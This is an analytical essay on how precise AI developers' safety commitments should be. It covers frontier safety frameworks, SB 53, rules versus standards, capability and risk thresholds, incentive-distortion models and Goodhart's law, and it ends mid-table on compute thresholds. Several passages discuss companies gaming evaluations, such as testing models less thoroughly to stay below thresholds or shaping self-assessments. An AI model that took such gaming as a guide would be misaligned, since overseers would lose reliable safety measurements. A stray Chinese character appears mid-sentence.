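# How precise a safety commitment should be: checkable criteria and criteria that track the harm

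## What a safety commitment consists of and what makes it precise

A safety commitment is an organisation's promise to limit harm that its activity could cause to other people. A chemical works may promise to keep a pollutant below a stated concentration, and a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) may promise to hold back a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Every such promise needs a criterion that describes when the organisation must act. The criterion can be something anyone can look up or measure, such as a date or a concentration, or it can describe the harm itself, in which case somebody has to judge whether the description fits. Lawyers and bank regulators have argued over this choice for decades. AI developers have faced it since 2023, and they have to write their commitments before they know what their next models will be able to do.

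### Safety frameworks

AI developers make most of their promises about severe risks in a safety framework, a published policy on how the company assesses and limits those risks. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The core of a framework is usually a conditional promise that if a model reaches a certain level of ability (a capability threshold), the company will add stronger safeguards or stop.

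The first safety framework appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. METR, a research group that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, compared the published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Some large developers are missing from that list. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to June 2026. It found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

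California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) now requires "large frontier developers" to write and publish a framework. According to the law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), these are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that develop models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

### The five parts of a commitment

Take the sentence "if a model can help a novice build a biological weapon, we will not release it without stronger safeguards". It reads as one promise, but whoever writes it has five things to settle:

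- the trigger, which is the condition that calls for action;
- the test, which is the measurement or observation that shows whether a model meets the trigger;
- the response, which is what the company then has to do;
- the judge, who decides whether the model has met the trigger and whether the response is good enough;
- the terms of amendment, on which the company may change the text.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early primer on such policies, used a slightly different division: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Its accountability category covers both oversight of decisions and changes to the policy. These are worth separating, because a company can specify exactly who judges its decisions without saying how the policy can be changed, or vice versa.

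The same goes for all five parts. SB 53 has firm rules for amendment. A developer must review its framework every year and publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days, according to a summary in the National Law Review. But the law lets each developer define its own thresholds, so the trigger can be as loose as the developer likes. Responses are often loose too. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. They found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as large as pausing development, and that readers often cannot tell who makes the final decision or has a veto. Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions. Without a log of changes and reasons, an outsider cannot easily tell an honest correction from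 a retreat. Revisions are frequent; METR's *Published company policies* lists versions of Anthropic's policy from 1.0 to 3.4.

An exact trigger therefore constrains a company very little if nobody has to run the test, or if the company can rewrite the threshold in the week a model crosses it.

### Legibility and fidelity

The two most important properties of a criterion are legibility and fidelity. Legibility is how easily an outsider can tell whether an organisation has kept its commitment. Fidelity is how closely the criterion tracks the harm the commitment is meant to prevent.

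A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is highly legible, because a driver with a speedometer and a police officer with a radar gun will reach the same answer. Its fidelity is only moderate, because speed is a measurable proxy for the real concern, which is crashes. The limit is under-inclusive because it allows driving at 50 in thick fog, which is dangerous, and over-inclusive because it forbids driving at 60 on an empty, dry road, which endangers almost nobody. A duty to drive reasonably would forbid the first and allow the second, so in principle its fidelity is better. But the driver and the officer may honestly disagree about what was reasonable, and the driver may learn the answer only in court. Lawyers call the speed limit a rule and the duty a standard. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) distinguishes the two by whether the law is given its content before or after people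 act.

Both properties appear, under other names, in official advice on AI. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommends tying thresholds to specific, testable observations, so that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. It also advises companies to keep narrowing the gap between what a threshold is meant to capture and how they currently measure it. It acknowledges that the science of testing AI models is too young for any fixed set of tests to detect every risk reliably, and suggests also using other evidence, such as expert forecasts.

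The condition "with the same information" matters because an AI developer has information that outsiders lack. Anyone at the roadside can measure a car's speed, but outsiders can't check whether a model has crossed even a perfectly worded threshold until the developer lets someone examine the model, the test results or the training records.

### Diver's three components

Colin Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) divides a rule's precision into three components. A rule is transparent if its words have well-defined and generally accepted meanings among the people it addresses. It is accessible if those people can apply it to a concrete case without excessive effort. It is congruent if applying it produces the behaviour the policymaker wanted.

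Diver's example is the retirement of airline pilots. Suppose a policymaker wants a pilot to stop flying once the expected cost of the accidents he might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. One possible rule bars anyone from flying after turning 60. It is transparent and takes seconds to apply, but it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some unsafe ones flying. A second rule bars anyone who poses an "unreasonable risk of an accident". It is short and close to the policymaker's purpose, but different people will read it differently. A third rule uses long tables to disqualify certain combinations of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and many other factors. The tables are objective and may separate safe pilots from unsafe ones quite well, but they are laborious to use.

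Fixing one fault in a rule tends to introduce another. If the policymaker exempts fit sixty-year-old pilots from the age limit, he has to define "fit". He could write "reasonably healthy", which is unclear, or "able to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes", which is clear but has little to do with flying.

Diver also warned against judging a rule by its wording alone. If pilots and inspectors all understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than 60", the two rules would be equally transparent. A vague rule that looks congruent can also miss its purpose if the people applying it misread it. Making a rule more transparent may therefore replace errors of misapplication, where people apply a good criterion wrongly, with errors of misspecification, where they correctly apply a bad one.

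Diver suggested measuring these components by giving a sample of the rule's audience a set of hypothetical cases. How often they agree with one another indicates transparency, how often they agree with the rulemaker's intended answers indicates congruence, and how long they take indicates accessibility. Diver thought these measures expensive and only approximate, but they show that the components are distinct, since people can agree quickly and unanimously on an answer the rulemaker didn't intend. For a safety commitment, fidelity means congruence. Legibility depends on transparency, accessibility, and outsiders' access to the evidence they need.

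### Strictness, complexity and bindingness

People who ask for a "more precise" commitment sometimes want a stricter one instead. But equally precise limits can differ enormously in what they allow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites official limits from other industries on the yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people. A British regulator treats a likelihood of one in ten thousand as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss regulator draws that line at one in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels. The Swiss limit is 100,000 times stricter, although both are plain numbers.

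Complexity is also separate from precision, although Kaplow uses the word "precision" for the amount of detail in a law. Diver's examples show that a rule can be clear with or without much detail. The age limit is simple and the medical tables are complicated, but both are clear. "Unreasonable risk" is simple but vague, and it stays vague if the drafter adds a list of factors to consider, such as age, alertness and experience, without saying how much each one counts.

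Bindingness concerns what happens to an organisation that breaks its commitment. SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, whether that framework is vague or exact. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear, and vague wording is unlikely to help. A framework can also be precise without being binding. xAI's relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breach of the framework's thresholds to decisions about release, and judged the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

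### Five kinds of criterion for AI

The criteria available to an AI developer range roughly from those that are easiest to check to those that track the harm most closely.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest criterion to check. Developers can measure it and forecast it early in development, which is why lawmakers use it as a first filter. But it is only an indirect measure of harm. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, points out that better algorithms may allow dangerous models at lower compute. A compute threshold can therefore miss small harmful models while requiring evaluators to assess many large harmless ones. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts about 98 statements in autumn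 2024. The experts disagreed about what role compute should play, but widely agreed that nobody should use it alone to decide whether a model's risk is unacceptable.

The next criterion is a benchmark score, which is the model's result on a fixed set of test tasks. Anyone with the model and the tasks can repeat the measurement. Unlike the amount of compute used to build the model, the score measures something the model can do. But answering biology questions well doesn't show that the model could help someone make a weapon.

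Most frameworks describe a capability instead. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, set one threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This threshold is much closer to the feared event, but someone has to judge what "significantly" means. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reports the same complaint about OpenAI's first framework, that observers could reasonably disagree over the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance".

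Estimated risk is closer still to the harm. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. For example, a developer might promise that releasing a model will not raise the likelihood of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Meta has taken an approach between described capability and estimated risk, in which it names catastrophic outcomes and assesses whether the model would uniquely enable someone to cause them.

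A criterion based on actual harm has perfect fidelity because it doesn't use a proxy, and deaths are not especially hard to count. But a commitment triggered by deaths takes effect too late to prevent them, and someone still has to show that the model contributed. SB 53 addresses the timing by defining catastrophic risk, in the National Law Review's summary, as a foreseeable, material risk that one incident caused by a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The quantities of harm are exact, but someone has to estimate whether a risk is foreseeable and material.

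### Risk thresholds compared with capability thresholds

The current disagreement is about the middle of this range. Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably.

One argument for risk thresholds is that society cares about harm, and a capability may turn out to be harmless. Another is that different risks can be measured in the same units. A company that counts expected deaths can hold biological and cyber risks to the same level, whereas one that sets separate capability thresholds may tolerate far more danger in one field without noticing. A third is that a limit fixed beforehand makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk a finished model carries is acceptable.

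The main objection to a fixed limit on risk is that nobody can yet estimate these risks well. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. A fixed limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate, since it can no longer argue about the acceptable level, and the method is subjective enough to allow this. Koessler and colleagues suggest outside checks, or splitting an estimate into stages, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, with a different assessor for each. Those steps would make manipulation harder but would not supply the missing data.

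The five-part division shows why a risk threshold can look more exact than a capability threshold but be less checkable. A risk limit of one in ten thousand is a precise trigger, but the test for whether it has been reached is very imprecise. Tests for a described capability give considerably less uncertain results, even though the description is a less precise trigger.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds, in sequence. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then maps how a model could lead to harm and works out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit without added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company relies mainly on it when deciding whether to train or release a model. The risk limit helps the company choose the capability threshold but doesn't determine it,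 at least until risk estimates improve.

This seems the right division of labour, but it depends on companies publishing the first step. Otherwise, outsiders may be able to check whether a model has crossed the threshold, but not whether the threshold is in the right place. Few companies had published this step by the end of 2025. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many of the definitions relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

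## When precision pays: two economic models

A legislature that wants to keep dangerous chemicals out of rivers can write a rule, such as a list of banned substances, or a standard, such as a ban on "hazardous substances" that a court interprets after a spill. Either way, somebody has to find out which chemicals are dangerous. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compared the two approaches by asking who pays for that work and how often. His analysis builds on a 1974 article by Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner and has been a starting point for later economists. Economists who study pay have a separate model of how well a criterion tracks what matters.

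### The break-even number of cases

A rule costs more to write than a standard, because the drafter has to study the chemicals before anyone has spilled any. But it costs less to use, because under a standard each business has to predict what a court would decide and each court has to examine the question afresh. Drafting is a one-time cost and the costs of use recur, so the rule is cheaper overall if there are enough cases.

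Suppose the rule costs $1,000,000 more to draft. Suppose also that one act in 100 ends up in court, and that a court spends $30,000 more on each case under the standard. That averages $300 per act. If nobody takes legal advice before acting, the rule pays for itself after about 3,300 acts. If everybody takes advice, and it costs $200 more to learn what the standard requires than to look up the rule, the standard costs $500 more per act and the break-even number falls to 2,000:

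N = extra drafting cost / (extra learning cost per act + share of acts adjudicated × extra cost per adjudication)

N = 1,000,000 / (200 + 0.01 × 30,000) = 2,000

The dollar figures are invented, and the formula simplifies Kaplow's model but keeps its central comparison. N counts acts, which can far outnumber lawsuits because, as Kaplow points out, a rule may guide countless people who never go to court. His example of a good subject for a rule is the disposal of dry-cleaning and automotive fluids, because many small businesses handle the same few substances and few of them could work out the environmental effects themselves. A detailed disposal rule for a chemical that hardly anyone uses might never apply.

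Rules can also improve behaviour. When people can easily look up the law, fewer of them avoid harmless activities out of caution, and fewer engage in harmful ones that they mistakenly think are safe. This benefit is a further saving per act, so it belongs in the denominator.

The calculation above assumes that the rule and the standard forbid the same conduct. If the rule misses harms that a court would have caught, this loss of fidelity must be subtracted from the rule's advantage. If the missed harms average $400 per act, the advantage shrinks from $500 to $100 per act and the break-even number rises to 10,000. If they average $500 or more, the rule never breaks even, however often it applies. For a commitment about catastrophes, the missed harms could easily outweigh all the drafting and legal costs.

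Kaplow would caution against assuming that courts apply the standard perfectly, though, because they have limited time and money. Tax codes and many safety regulations draw finer distinctions than a jury would if asked what was reasonable. And a distinction that a court draws after people have acted can only have influenced those who anticipated it.

### Rare, varied and changing conduct

The formula favours standards when conduct is rare, because the drafting cost is spread over few acts. It also favours them when conduct is varied. If 2,000 acts fall into 20 types and each type needs its own million-dollar study, each study serves only 100 acts. Change favours standards too, because a rule may become outdated before it recovers its drafting cost. A rule that covers 1,000 acts a year takes two years to break even, so it never will if the drafter has to redo the work every year.

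Kaplow thinks people overstate how much changing conditions count against rules. Legislators and agencies often revise tax and environmental rules, and a rule they will later replace still gives guidance in the meantime. Change also makes it harder to predict how a standard will be applied. Courts can convert a standard into a rule by setting a precedent, and some regulators begin with principles and add rules as they learn. Delaying a rule makes sense if courts and regulators use the time to gather information, but people go without its guidance until it arrives. Kaplow observes that courts set many precedents knowing little more than they did at the start.

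Decisions about releasing advanced AI models are rare, varied and fast-changing, all of which favor standards. If twelve companies each made five such decisions a year, they would need 33 years to reach 2,000. But each decision also costs much more than in the example. Suppose a company has to spend $50,000 more on staff time to decide whether a model would "significantly help" a novice than to check a number. With the other figures unchanged, the rule breaks even after about 20 decisions, or four months, so rarity alone isn't enough to justify a standard. The better arguments for standards are that the technology changes quickly and that nobody may yet know how to draft a rule that tracks the harm.

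In *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, Eric Posner doubts that lawmakers can use Kaplow's model. They would need to know the costs of drafting, enforcement, and legal advice, and the probability of accidents among people who know the law and among people who don't. A study thorough enough to supply all this would also tell them what the rule should say, so they would never have a reason to issue a standard. If they rely on rough guesses instead, they have to decide whether guessing is good enough, then how to decide that, and so on. Posner adds that real courts and legislatures do nothing like this calculation and mostly imitate earlier law.

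The objection is persuasive against using the formula to get an exact answer, but less so against using it as a rough guide. Posner partly accepts rough use, since he agrees that models can help people notice the right variables. A drafter can know that a situation will come up thousands of times without knowing where to draw the line.

### Catastrophic harm and promises without a court

Kaplow mainly analyses laws that influence people through the prospect of a later judgement. Such laws work tolerably well for chemical spills, where many businesses can learn from one bad case. A judgement after a pandemic comes too late to prevent it, and there may be no later cases for it to guide.

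A regulator could also apply a standard before release, as licensing authorities do, instead of waiting for the harm. Kaplow says his analysis changes for licences, because a definite decision comes before the effect whether the law is a rule or a standard. People's ability to predict the law then matters less, and careful judgement in each case matters more because it directly controls what happens next. But reviewing every act instead of one in 100 raises the costs, and the formula then gives 1,000,000 / (200 + 30,000), or about 33 cases. Judging every case in advance therefore solves the timing problem but strengthens the economic argument for writing down what the reviewers learn.

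Another premise is that the threat of paying damages makes people careful. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, note that this fails for banks whose collapse could damage the whole economy, because they couldn't pay for the harm. The same would be true of an AI company. If it had $10 billion and caused $1 trillion of damage, it could pay only 1% of it. A clear rule doesn't help if damages are the only penalty. The company needs to face consequences before the harm occurs, such as a fine for breaking the rule or a refusal of permission to release a model.

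A voluntary promise usually has no court either, so customers, journalists and governments have to work out for themselves what it means, usually with less information than a court could demand. Setting the share of acts adjudicated to zero raises the break-even number in the original example from 2,000 to 5,000, but this makes vague promises look better only because the formula leaves out these outsiders' costs. If 50 outside groups each spend $1,000 more to assess a company's decision under a vague promise, that adds $50,000 per decision, and the break-even number falls to about 20. The company that writes the promise pays none of this, so it has too little reason to be precise.

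### How uncertainty affects care

Vague law also changes how careful people are, though it isn't obvious whether it makes them more or less so. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) models a business that chooses a level of risk, x, to impose on others. The paper, a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, formalises arguments from Calfee and Craswell's 1984 article. More risk brings the business a larger benefit, B(x), and causes other people a larger expected loss, L(x). The best level for society is x*, where a little more risk would add as much loss as benefit. If the law sets a known limit at x* and makes violators pay for the harm they cause, the business chooses exactly x*.

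Now suppose the business doesn't know where a court will set the limit. It knows only F(x), the probability that a court will find x too risky. Its expected profit is B(x) − F(x)L(x), and at x* its gain from adding a little more risk is:

[1 − F(x*)] L′(x*) − F′(x*) L(x*)

Here L′ is the extra loss from a little more risk, and F′ is the extra chance of liability. The part before the minus sign is the temptation to be careless, since the business may escape liability and leave others with the extra loss. The part after it is the reward for caution, since a little more care raises the chance of paying nothing. The business takes too much risk if the temptation is larger and too little if the reward is larger.

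For example, let x be the yearly probability of an accident, and suppose a court's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 4%. If the right level of risk is 3%, a business running that risk has a 75% chance of liability and can cut it to 50% by reducing the risk to 2%. The expression is negative, so the business will be overcautious. If the right level is 0.1%, the business has only a 2.5% chance of liability at that level and a 25% chance at ten times that risk. The expression is positive, so the business will be careless. The size of the accident makes no difference because it multiplies both parts of the expression equally.

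Calfee and Craswell found that overcaution is quite likely even when courts err equally in both directions. Kaplow mentions the common suggestion that this is why doctors practise overly defensive medicine. The main exception is when proper care means reducing the risk almost to zero, as it does with catastrophes. The example's range is lopsided around 0.1%, but some lopsidedness is hard to avoid because an acceptable probability can't be below zero. A company that couldn't pay the full damages would have even less reason to be careful.

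The problem has remedies other than precision. Lawmakers can set a stricter nominal standard than they want, to offset the carelessness. They can also use a fixed fine. In the model, the correct fine is the extra expected loss from a little more risk divided by the extra chance of punishment. Suppose the accident would do $1 billion of damage and the fine is the only penalty. One more percentage point of risk adds $10 million of expected loss and, in the example, 25 percentage points to the chance of punishment, so the fine should be $40 million. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, and its definition of a catastrophe starts at about $1 billion of damage. The example is too simple to show what California's cap should be, but it suggests that a small fine combined with a vague standard gives a company little reason to take care.

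### When only the company knows its costs

Kaplow's model assumes that everyone knows what it costs to comply. Kotowski and colleagues drop that assumption and find an advantage of standards that is unrelated to drafting costs. A regulator that waits before setting the requirement can learn from what companies do in the meantime.

Their main example is the capital that banks must hold. Suppose, for illustration, that extra capital in a bank is worth 5 to the rest of society, and costs some banks 2 and others 10. The regulator would like only the low-cost banks to hold more, but it can't tell which they are and has to set one requirement for all. With a rule, it can only go by its prior estimate, and it should demand more capital if it thinks more than five banks in eight have low costs. With a standard, it tells banks to take due care, watches how much capital they choose, and then sets the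 requirement. Banks that guessed too low have to make expensive adjustments, and those that guessed too high waste money. Kotowski and colleagues find that what the regulator learns from the banks' choices is often worth these costs when it starts out very uncertain and there are many small banks.

A single large bank can exploit the same arrangement. Suppose raising capital later costs an extra 4, so a low-cost bank that could have raised it for 2 at the start would have to spend 6. That exceeds the social benefit of 5, so a regulator trying to maximise welfare won't insist on it. The bank foresees this and starts with too little capital. The regulator would have done better to announce a rule at the outset.

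AI development looks more like the large bank case. A few companies build most of the strongest models, and they know far more than regulators about what safeguards would cost. A company that has already trained a model and promised it to customers can argue that stopping now would cost too much, even if stopping earlier would have been cheap. This is a reason to set the required response before training, even if the trigger is left partly to judgement.

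### Measures that distort effort

The models so far mostly take the content of a rule as given and deal with when somebody should settle it. Research on pay addresses the harder question of what happens when a measurable criterion doesn't match the goal. An employer who can't observe everything a worker does has to base pay on something measurable. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several tasks, or one task with several dimensions. Pay based on results rewards work but also exposes the worker to luck, so the employer faces a tradeoff when the worker dislikes risk. Strong rewards also draw effort away from tasks the employer measures badly.

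George Baker's 2002 article *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* characterizes a performance measure by how much it distorts effort and how noisy it is. In a safety commitment, the public or a regulator takes the employer's role and the company takes the worker's. In a simple case, the company can spend effort on only two things, reducing danger and improving its test results without reducing danger. On a graph, the horizontal axis shows effort spent on reducing danger, and the vertical axis shows effort spent on improving test results. An arrow along the horizontal axis represents what matters to the public. A second arrow represents what the measure rewards, and θ (theta) is the angle between the two.

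The cosine of θ is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose it is 0.6, which means the angle is about 53 degrees. If both arrows have length 1, the measure goes up by 0.6 for each unit of effort spent on reducing danger and by 0.8 for each unit spent on improving test results.

Let s be the strength of the incentive, meaning how much the company gains for each point on the measure. Each activity costs the company half the square of the effort spent on it, so each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. The company does best by putting 0.6s units of effort into reducing danger and 0.8s into improving test results, at a total cost of ½s². The public gains 0.6s, so the net value is 0.6s − ½s². This is highest when s is 0.6, where it equals 0.18, compared with a maximum of 0.5 under a perfect measure.

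Noise adds another cost. The measured result may differ from what the company's effort deserved, because of luck or because two honest assessors disagree. Let σ² be the variance of these errors and r the company's dislike of risk. Bearing the risk costs the company ½rσ²s², so the net value becomes s cos θ − ½s²(1 + rσ²). The best incentive strength is cos θ / (1 + rσ²), and the value achieved is:

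value = ½ cos²θ / (1 + rσ²)

The product rσ² is the noise cost. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that the value equals the best achievable value (½ here) multiplied by cos²θ for alignment and by 1 / (1 + rσ²) for noise. A measure therefore needs to do reasonably well on both factors, because it is worth little if it is overwhelmingly noisy or tracks something irrelevant, however well it does on the other factor.

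### A crisp measure against a faithful one

Now compare the crisp measure, with a cosine of 0.6 and no noise, with a faithful one that has a cosine of 0.95 but depends on judgement. The crisp measure always achieves 0.18. The value of the faithful one depends on its noise cost:

| Noise cost of the faithful measure | Best incentive strength | Value achieved | Better measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.45 | Faithful |
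| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.30 | Faithful |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.23 | Faithful |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.18 | About equal |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.11 | Crisp |

The break-even noise cost is (0.95 / 0.6)² − 1, or about 1.5. It depends heavily on how good the crisp measure is. If better test design raised that measure's cosine from 0.6 to 0.8, the faithful measure would be better only if its noise cost were below about 0.4. If the cosine fell to 0.3, the faithful measure would be better at any noise cost below about 9. Bank regulators face a similar choice between a leverage ratio, which is crisp, and risk models, which are meant to be faithful.

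The table also shows that a noisy measure should carry a weaker incentive. At a noise cost of 1.5, the best strength is 0.38 for the faithful measure and 0.6 for the crisp one. A company shouldn't face a huge automatic penalty because one panel of experts found its safeguards inadequate when another panel might have approved them. The model supports attaching firmer consequences to the parts of a commitment that people can assess reliably, provided those parts also track the harm reasonably well.

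Noise in this model means honest error that the company can't influence, but companies can often influence the verdict on a vague safety criterion. If a company chooses the assessor, or drafts the report the assessor relies on, it can get a better verdict by improving its arguments. The criterion then rewards persuasion as well as safety, which lowers its cosine. A criterion with a cosine of 0.95 when an independent judge applies it could have a much lower one when the company judges itself. At 0.6, it would have no advantage over the crisp measure even without noise.

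### Goodhart's law

Schools often give pupils standardised tests without using the scores to set teachers' pay. In *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006) repeat Baker's explanation that pay based on scores would encourage teachers to "teach to the test". Scores would rise without pupils learning more, and would then be a worse measure of what pupils had learned. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

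Baker's model makes the law more exact. With the crisp measure above, the net value is 0.6s − ½s², where s is the strength of the incentive. It rises until s reaches 0.6, then falls, reaching zero at 1.2. Beyond that it is negative, meaning the company spends so much on improving test results that the public would be better off with no incentive. So a distorted measure can be a useful target if the incentive is moderate. Raising the penalties attached to a poor proxy can make a commitment worse, even though it looks tougher.

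Past data can also make a proxy look better than it is. In Kaarbøe and Olsen's version of the model, a worker's ability raises both the measured result and the employer's true benefit, so the two tend to move together even if the effort that improves one does little for the other. Scores on a biology benchmark may likewise track dangerous ability across existing AI models, because more capable models do better at both. That doesn't show what will happen once a company has a strong reason to keep its score under a threshold, since the company could either make its model less dangerous or test it less thoroughly.

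Measures can distort effort even without formal penalties or bonuses. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that teachers may teach to the test even without a bonus, because high scores make them look talented and can lead to a raise later. A voluntary commitment can distort a company's effort in the same way if customers or investors reward what they can see.

The same paper contains an argument for crisp criteria. An employer could promote whoever seems most able on all the evidence, or could commit to promoting whoever has the best verifiable results. The second policy will sometimes promote the wrong person, but it stops workers from putting their effort into softer evidence that impresses the boss. It can be the better policy when such mistakes do little enough harm, but releasing a dangerous model may do too much. That favours letting soft evidence add restrictions but never letting it exempt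 a company from a checkable restriction.

Kaplow's analysis includes a related exception for laws that have to prevent evasion, such as tax law. Detailed rules published in advance can help people get round these laws, so some uncertainty may be desirable. This suggests that an AI company should publish the threshold and the required response but keep the exact test questions secret.

### What the cosine leaves out

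The simple formula treats the company's activities as independent, so it can make a measure look worse than it is. Budde gives an example in which only one of two tasks matters but the measure rewards both equally. The formula implies that the measure could achieve at most half of the best possible value, but the true figure is three quarters if doing either task makes the other easier. With enough risk aversion, the employer even prefers this measure to a perfectly aligned one with the same signal-to-noise ratio. Similarly, a commitment to run many safety tests might do more good than it seems if the testing staff and equipment also make it easier to build safeguards.

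The model also assumes smooth incentives, in which each extra point brings the same reward. Most safety commitments have a threshold, and a company just below it has much more reason to manipulate its result than one far below. The model also measures value as an average, so a criterion that works well in 99 ordinary cases and fails in the hundredth may score highly, even though that one failure could outweigh everything else if it is a catastrophe. Nobody has measured θ for a real safety commitment, so the numbers in the comparison illustrate how the trade-off works but don't show where any existing threshold falls.

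Both models also assume that a lawmaker or employer chooses the criterion to get good behaviour from someone else. An AI company that writes its own safety framework chooses the criterion and also has to meet it. It has a reason to choose a precise measure that it can satisfy easily, or one that sounds as if it tracks the harm but that the company will interpret itself. Neither model includes a check on that choice.

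## How a fixed criterion comes apart from the harm

A criterion can fail to track the harm even when everybody follows it in good faith, either because the drafter had the wrong cases in mind or because the world changed afterwards. American courts dealt with the first problem in cases about railway crossings in the 1920s and 1930s. The second is now arising with laws on advanced AI.

### Stop, get out and look

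Nathan Goodman was driving a truck over a railway crossing in daylight when a train going at least 60 miles per hour killed him. His widow sued the railway, which replied that his own carelessness had caused his death. She argued that a railway building 243 feet up the line had hidden the train until he was about 20 feet from the first rail. A jury found for her, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her in *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver who can't otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near must stop and get out of his vehicle. Juries usually decide what counts as due care, but Holmes thought courts should lay down a clear standard of conduct "once for all". In the terms lawyers use now, he was turning the standard of due care into a rule.

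The rule lasted less than seven years. John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, had to cross four tracks on a busy street, and box cars standing on the first track blocked his view. He stopped, looked and listened. He heard no bell or whistle, so he drove on, and a passenger train hit him on the second track. The lower courts applied Holmes's rule and ruled against him because he hadn't got out to look. Justice Benjamin Cardozo's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co.* (1934) sent the case back for a jury to decide.

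Cardozo considered what would have happened if Pokora had obeyed. If he had left the truck on the first track, the box cars might have rolled into it. If he had left it near the kerb, whatever he saw would have been out of date by the time he walked back and drove across. A train at 30 miles per hour covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds. Looking helps only if the driver can see further up the line than a train travels while he walks back, starts the engine and crosses. If he can see only 300 feet, a train just out of sight could reach the crossing in about seven seconds at that speed. Cardozo concluded that getting out would be futile at many crossings and dangerous at some.

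The rule still required judgement about whether a driver could be sure in some other way. Its exact part was the先 requirement to get out, and that part failed. Cardozo thought Holmes had decided Goodman's case correctly, because Goodman had a clear space of eighteen feet in which he could have seen the train from his seat. Holmes had therefore announced a duty to get out in a case that didn't test whether getting out was any use.

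Cardozo accepted that courts sometimes declare standards of prudent conduct, but said they should take those standards from "the facts of life" and be most cautious where there is no background of experience. Holmes had no such background for his rule, because few drivers ever got out to look. The rule also fit poorly at unusual crossings, where drivers most need guidance.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

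Lawmakers seeking to regulate advanced AI had even less experience to draw on, since no model had yet caused a catastrophe. Many chose training compute as their criterion. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, although the developer may contest this. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

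A developer can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it starts. Suppose it has 25,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, and expects to use 40% of that capacity. Together the chips will perform 10^19 operations per second, so they will reach 10^26 operations after 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. Tests of a model's capabilities can't be run until the model exists. SB 53 can therefore apply before then, because a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it begins training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations.

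Compute was easy to count and, for several years, a reasonable guide to ability, which helps explain why lawmakers liked it. Caputo (2025) describes how developers improved their models mainly by enlarging pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. That took scarce chips and large amounts of energy, which regulators could track. Regulators could also predict roughly how capable the next model would be from "scaling laws", which relate the resources used in training to performance.

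### How the line drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs C operations today will need C / 6^t operations after t years. The table applies this formula to a capability that needed 10^26 operations when lawmakers set the threshold, and adds a slower rate for comparison.

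| Years after drafting | Operations needed, sixfold yearly gain | Operations needed, threefold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
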